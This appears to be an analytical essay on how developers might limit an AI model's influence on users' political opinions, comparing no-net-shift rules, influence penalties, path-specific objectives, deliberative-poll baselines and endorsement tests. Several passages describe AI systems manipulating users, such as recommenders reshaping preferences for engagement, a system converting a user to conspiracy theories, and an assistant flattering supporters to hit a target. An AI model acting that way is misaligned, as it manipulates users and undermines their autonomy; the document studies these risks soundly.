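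Stray and colleagues defend a standard of equal approval with political arguments that also allow opinions to change. They cite John Stuart Mill, who thought people should hear opposing views in their most persuasive form, and John Rawls, who thought people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Someone who didn't know which side of the debate she would be on might well choose a rule that gave both sides a good hearing, but she would have no obvious reason to want everyone's opinion to stay the same.

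A content check that is relied on this heavily has to cover more than accuracy. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking and the choice of reference point among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion, and an explanation can use either while being accurate.

The main objection is that an assistant reaches so many people that even its legitimate influence is a public matter. A textbook used in every school also reaches a whole generation, and the public bodies that review textbooks normally check what the books contain rather than which conclusions students reach. An assistant with the same reach may deserve similar outside review, but its reach alone doesn't show that the developer should cancel the effects of accurate information.

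### Aiming for no net shift

A developer that aimed for no net shift would edit the answer until average support matched the level in the comparison group. This approach is appealing because a private company would avoid changing the outcome of a referendum and would not have to decide which changes of opinion are good.

Editing the answer to prevent this shift could leave some users misinformed. Suppose that 40% of users had imagined a much looser law than Oregon's, and that learning about the safeguards raises their support by 5 points. The other 60% already knew about the safeguards, so their support doesn't change, and the average shift is 2 points. The developer could remove the safeguards from the answer, but it would knowingly leave 40% of its users with a false picture of the law.

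Instead of hiding anything, the developer could add a true argument against legalisation. Suppose the new argument lowers everyone's support by 2 points:

0.4 × (5 − 2) + 0.6 × (0 − 2) = 0

The average is back where it started, but now every user's opinion has changed. The 60% whose opinions the original answer did not change have become less favourable, only because other people had something to learn. If the added argument was important, it belonged in the answer anyway. If it was not, the developer chose it for its effect on opinion, which is the sort of steering the rule was meant to prevent.

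An assistant could also leave average opinion unchanged by telling each user what they already believe. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this mirroring of each user's bias "reflective neutrality". They see some merit in it, since users get a system that suits them, but warn that it may reinforce users' biases. Such an assistant would satisfy a rule against shifting average opinion even if it moved supporters and opponents further apart.

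Fisher and colleagues think complete neutrality is impossible, partly because nobody can be certain of an action's consequences, and partly because neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance. But they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. These include refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, and having many systems with different leanings. Fisher and colleagues don't argue for zero influence, and none of the eight approaches requires users' opinions to stay the same.

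Under a looser version of the rule, a developer would tolerate small shifts and look for patterns across topics. One shift of 2 points is weak evidence that an assistant is slanted. It would be stronger evidence if 18 of 20 answers on unrelated issues moved opinion towards the same party. If each direction were equally likely, a pattern at least that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 2,500 tries. The missing facts might still favour one party, so the developer would have to examine the answers before calling them biased.

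### Writing the limit as a formula

Instead of requiring a shift of exactly zero, a developer could treat influence as a cost:

score = usefulness − w × distance between users' values with the assistant and under a baseline

The baseline plays the same role as the comparison condition in an experiment. The simplest distance is the gap between the two averages, and w is the amount of usefulness the developer would give up to avoid one point of shift. With invented figures for usefulness, three versions of the answer on assisted dying might score as follows:

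| Version | Usefulness out of 100 | Shift in points | Score if w = 5 | Score if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 80 | 2 | 70 | 60 |
| Safeguards cut to one line | 70 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 65 |
| Refusal | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The full answer scores highest if the weight w is below about 6.7, the shortened answer if w is between 6.7 and 120, and refusing if w is above 120. The right weight depends on how bad it is to influence people, which is the question the developer was trying to settle. This simple distance also does not distinguish a point of support gained from a true fact from one gained from a trick.

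In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a more refined penalty for systems that choose what people see in an online feed. Such a system can increase engagement by giving people what they like, or by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. The researchers propose predicting these changes before release, using a model trained on records of what users saw and chose. The designer then compares the predicted changes with "safe shifts", changes that seem unlikely to be harmful.

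As a baseline for safety, they tried both the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if the system picked content at random. The penalty depends on how much the recommended items would appeal to her under those baseline preferences, so a system is penalized for content that appeals to her only because the system has changed her preferences.

In a simulation, the penalty worked largely as intended. Without it, a system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score on initial preferences rose to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was 30%. The loss was 14% when they trained the system on a learned model of the users, as a company would probably have to do.

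The simulated users' preferences varied along a single dimension, and the researchers designed the setting to reward manipulation. They also acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will discourage some harmless ones.

Both baselines are hard to apply to an explanation of assisted dying. If the baseline is users' initial opinions, any learning that changes an opinion counts as a deviation. Using random content as the baseline requires someone to choose where that content comes from. If random web pages on assisted dying would raise support by 3 points, the assistant's 2-point increase would be 1 point below the baseline.

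But this penalty has an advantage over a simple gap between averages, because it accounts for whether the content would also have appealed to the user's earlier self. An opponent of legalisation might find the explanation useful both before and after it softened her view. People on both sides tend to approve of balanced answers, so this kind of penalty might not apply to the explanation.

### Removing the incentive to influence

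In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove a system's incentive to influence people without penalising every change. They call a part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and deliberate interference with it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are one of their examples.

Their method traces how an action leads to a reward and ignores any effect that passes through the delicate part. In one illustration, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to earn the 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing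 and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short way.

Suppose a developer trains its assistant on users' ratings, and supporters of legalisation rate its answers more highly than opponents do. Training could then favour answers that turn opponents into supporters. With a path-specific objective, the developer would instead train the assistant on an estimate of the rating each user would have given if her opinion had developed as it would after a default answer. Training would then not reward the assistant for converting her.

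The method would not necessarily remove the 2-point shift. If users' views change because they learn about safeguards, and nothing in training rewarded that change, there is no incentive for the method to remove. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can leave side effects in place, and that it is safe only if those side effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable against such effects, because people already face influences from many directions. But the shifts of a few points after non-directive conversations suggest that beliefs can still drift a little when nobody is trying to change them.

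Their simulation of a recommender system shows the same limitation. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, and the path-specific objective slowed the drift but did not stop it. The method also requires a causal model, and beyond a single step, experiments can't establish the necessary effects without further assumptions. It is a good safeguard against an assistant that learns to change people's views for gain, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether an unintended shift is acceptable.

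### Accepting what a fair process would produce

Hewitt and colleagues argue that an assistant's influence on users' opinions is more likely to be desirable if it resembles what happens in a deliberative poll. People who disagree about assisted dying might still agree on a fair way to form an opinion, even though they can't agree on which way an assistant should move opinion.

There are three arguments for choosing deliberative polls. First, talking to people who disagree is not partisan. Second, participants learn from hearing opposing experts and citizens with different concerns. Third, participants keep their autonomy, since they change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they accept.

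No proposal in *DeliberationBench* concerns assisted dying, so the developer would have to commission a poll. If support for legalisation also rose in the poll, the developer would have some reason to accept the 2-point rise caused by its assistant. If support fell, the developer would look for the cause. Disabled participants might have described pressures that the assistant mentioned only in passing, in which case its answer should explain them more fully.

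A single poll could not settle whether 2 points is the right amount. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average change among 500 participants has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.2 points. The poll could reveal a large divergence, but it could barely distinguish a 2-point shift from none. *DeliberationBench* looks for a resemblance across 65 proposals, which is a more realistic use of such data than judging a single answer.

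Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits of comparing assistants with polls. Experts still choose what goes into a briefing, so no poll is free of bias. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share it. Poll results also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An assistant might sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by supplying a fact that the participants never heard. They therefore recommend investigating large differences case by case and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the company behind the model.

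They also advise against training a model to match the polls. Suppose a poll raised support by 6 points and the developer rewarded its assistant for doing the same. The assistant might produce that shift by flattering supporters or playing down objections. The results would match, but the users would not have gone through anything like deliberation. The poll is useful only if the assistant isn't trained to reproduce its result.

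This standard suits public questions such as assisted dying better than private ones. A law binds everyone, so it makes sense to ask what a cross-section of the public would think after a fair discussion. Someone deciding whether to stay in her religion has less reason to care how such a discussion would have changed the views of 500 strangers.

### Accepting what users would endorse

The last option leaves the judgement to the people whose views have changed. A developer would explain to users what changed their views and accept the change if they still agreed with their new views. Anthropic's rule of thumb, which treats influence as suspect if the person would be upset to learn of it, is similar.

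*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that values are malleable and can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways. An AI system should not cause illegitimate changes or hold back legitimate ones. Asking users whether they endorse a change is one way to try to tell which kind it is.

An assistant's influence can change the values a user judges that influence by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates the idea, and seeing them scores −100 by his own standards. But seeing them makes him a believer, and from then on he scores each further viewing at +100. His total is back to zero after two steps and positive after three. If the system maximizes the sum of his scores over three or more steps, it will convert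 him, and Bob will endorse the result.

Relying on the earlier self can fail too. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep him writing poetry long after he wanted to stop.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose values should count, and find a weakness in each:

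| What the system tries to satisfy | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Their final values | Earlier objections to the influence count for nothing |
| Their initial values | People may get stuck with views they would have outgrown |
| The values they would have had without the system | It can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
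| Their values at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Only their immediate reaction | Influence can pay off at once, as with clickbait |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must prefer the system to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last row is the researchers' own proposal and comes closest to a sound test of endorsement. A shift passes only if the person would welcome the system's behaviour under both her original values and those she might come to hold. Bob's conversion fails because his earlier self objects. Many users would probably accept an accurate explanation of assisted dying both before and after any change in their values, since they asked for one. But someone who regards her opposition as a religious duty might not want to read anything that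 could weaken it, and under a strict version of the test her objection would rule out the answer. Carroll and colleagues note that their mathematics does not let people directly express a preference about being influenced, such as "I want facts to change my mind, but not flattery".

A developer could try a more modest version. Before the explanation, it would ask volunteers whether they would want accurate information to change their view. Afterwards, it would give a randomly chosen group of them an account of the answer's influence, including what the answer left out. If support stayed 2 points higher among people who read this account, they would seem to stand by the change. If the increase fell to half a point, most of the shift would have depended on something that people rejected, or at least doubted, once they knew about it.

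Even this version is imperfect, because explaining the influence to users also influences them. The explanation should therefore state which facts played a part and what was left out, so that users can judge the reasons.

### Where the approaches disagree

If the shift comes from a fault in the answer, the developer's choice of approach matters less than it seems. The table compares three possible causes of the 2-point shift.

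| Cause of the shift | Content only | No net shift | Fair process | User endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer omits the belief that life is sacred | Change it | Change it | Probably change it | Probably change it |
| The answer uses only supporters' terms, such as "aid in dying" | Change it | Change it | Probably change it | Probably change it |
| Readers learn about Oregon's safeguards | Keep it | Change it | Keep it if informed deliberation has a similar effect | Keep it if readers stand by their new view |

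The serious disagreement is over shifts caused by accurate information in an answer that treats both sides fairly. A rule of no net shift is hardest to defend in this case, because the developer would have to withhold the information or shift other people's opinions in the opposite direction. When developers measure a shift, it is better to look for a fault than to try to reduce the shift itself.

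### Silence also has effects

An assistant that refused to discuss assisted dying would still affect what people believe. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours whichever side is stronger. Where assisted dying is illegal, silence leaves the law and any misconceptions about it in place. They add that even a plain fact can look like an endorsement. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, an assistant that replies only with the current share may seem to approve of that share.

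A defender of limits could reply that changing someone's opinion is different from leaving it alone. A doctor who gives bad advice usually bears more blame than a stranger who gives none. But the comparison is weaker when a user has asked a question and the developer has measured how the answer would affect users' opinions. If the developer knows that 40% of users misunderstand the law and withholds the correction to keep their opinions from shifting, it has chosen to leave them mistaken.

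A limit on an assistant's unrequested influence is easier to justify than a limit on the effects of answers that users seek. An assistant that raised assisted dying during a conversation about recipes would be interfering in a way that an assistant answering a question about it would not.

### Measurement as a tool for steering

A developer that can measure influence precisely can also use those measurements to steer users' opinions. Suppose it tests 20 accurate and fair versions of the answer, and their effects range from −2 to +4 points. It could publish the version that suits its owners or a friendly government, and every sentence would still pass a fact-check. The formula for limiting influence can also be misused if somebody replaces the baseline with the opinion they want users to hold, because a program that minimises the distance from the baseline will then move people towards that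 opinion.

Carroll and colleagues consider a version of this worry in their 2024 paper. They reply that anyone who wants to influence people can already reward a system for doing so, and that avoiding unwanted influence is the harder problem. This is a fair defence of their mathematics, but it is less convincing as a defence of a company's private records of which sentences influence which users, since those records would save a manipulator a lot of work.

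Refusing to measure would not solve the problem either, because an assistant can have a slant that nobody has measured. The developer could reduce the risk by deciding before a test what result would lead to a change, letting outsiders run the test, and publishing the effects of every version it tried.

### Different rules for facts and values

Some explanations are meant to change what users believe. If an assistant explains that vaccines do not cause autism and belief in the link doesn't fall, the explanation has failed, yet it would satisfy a rule of no net influence. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by testing equal approval only on policy questions that involve values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not on factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing.

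Assisted dying doesn't clearly belong to either group, because support for a law depends partly on beliefs about how it works. The developer could accept the part of the shift that comes from correcting those beliefs and examine the rest. To separate the two, it could give some users only a list of Oregon's safeguards and others the full answer. If the list raised support by 1.5 points and the full answer by 2, learning about the safeguards could explain most of the shift.

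The remaining half-point could be legitimate. A reader may meet a moral argument she had never considered and find it convincing, which is a good reason to change her mind. The developer also cannot measure moral influence by subtracting 1.5 from 2, since facts can affect people differently when an argument accompanies them. Separating the effect of the facts from that of the argument requires the same sort of causal assumptions as path-specific objectives.

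Developers could still use different rules for facts and values. They should judge an assistant's influence on factual beliefs by whether users end up closer to the evidence. There is no agreed standard for which values users should hold, so developers should judge influence on values mainly by how the change came about.

### Whether small shifts could narrow a society's views

Judging each answer separately could miss a danger that builds up over many answers. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn them again from the users they have influenced. They argue that this loop could reduce the variety of views and leave a society confidently stuck with false or harmful beliefs.

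Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of people who are all trying to estimate an unknown number. People make their own noisy observations and share their beliefs with the AI, which combines them and reports back. A person who hears the AI's estimate treats it as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what she told the AI earlier. Her original evidence therefore counts twice, then again in the next round. The group ends up stuck on a false answer if

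(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to exceed the threshold. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. The people in the model also never talk to one another or realise that the AI is repeating their own views. Real users can check facts elsewhere, and real AI systems have other sources of information.

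The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their views, and their opinions ended up bunched near one extreme on all four topics. But the same model played both the people and the authority, and the researchers instructed the simulated people how much to trust the authority. The simulation shows that lock-in is possible under these conditions, but it doesn't show that real users would behave this way.

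Evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. The variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure of variety, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures they tried pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

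The researchers call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The messages also show what people used the chatbot for, which may differ from what they believe. For example, a user might stop asking about religion without changing her religious views.

A feedback loop between models and users could enlarge a small shift in opinion on assisted dying. Suppose a model's answer raises support by 2 points, and half of any shift carries over into the next model's answers because that model learns from the people whose opinions moved. Later models would add 1 point, then 0.5 and so on, bringing the total to 4. If the whole shift carried over each time, opinion would keep moving until it reached the end of the scale. Nobody has measured the share that carries over, but a balanced answer should keep it low by continuing to present the losing side's arguments.

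Limiting how far an assistant shifts users' average opinion would do little to keep their opinions varied, because supporters and opponents could move closer together without changing the average. They might do so because they found common ground or because they all absorbed the same few arguments. To tell which, a developer would have to track the spread of opinions and the range of reasons people give, as well as the average.

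Fisher and colleagues suggest another safeguard: offering many AI systems with different leanings and telling users what those leanings are. Having systems from different companies may not be enough, though, since the six models in *DeliberationBench* had very similar effects on opinion. The systems would have to differ in the arguments they present, and people would have to use more than one.

Trying to keep users' opinions from changing could also cause stagnation. If AI assistants had existed in 1800, a strict rule of no net influence would have required them to leave average support for slavery unchanged, however good the arguments against it.
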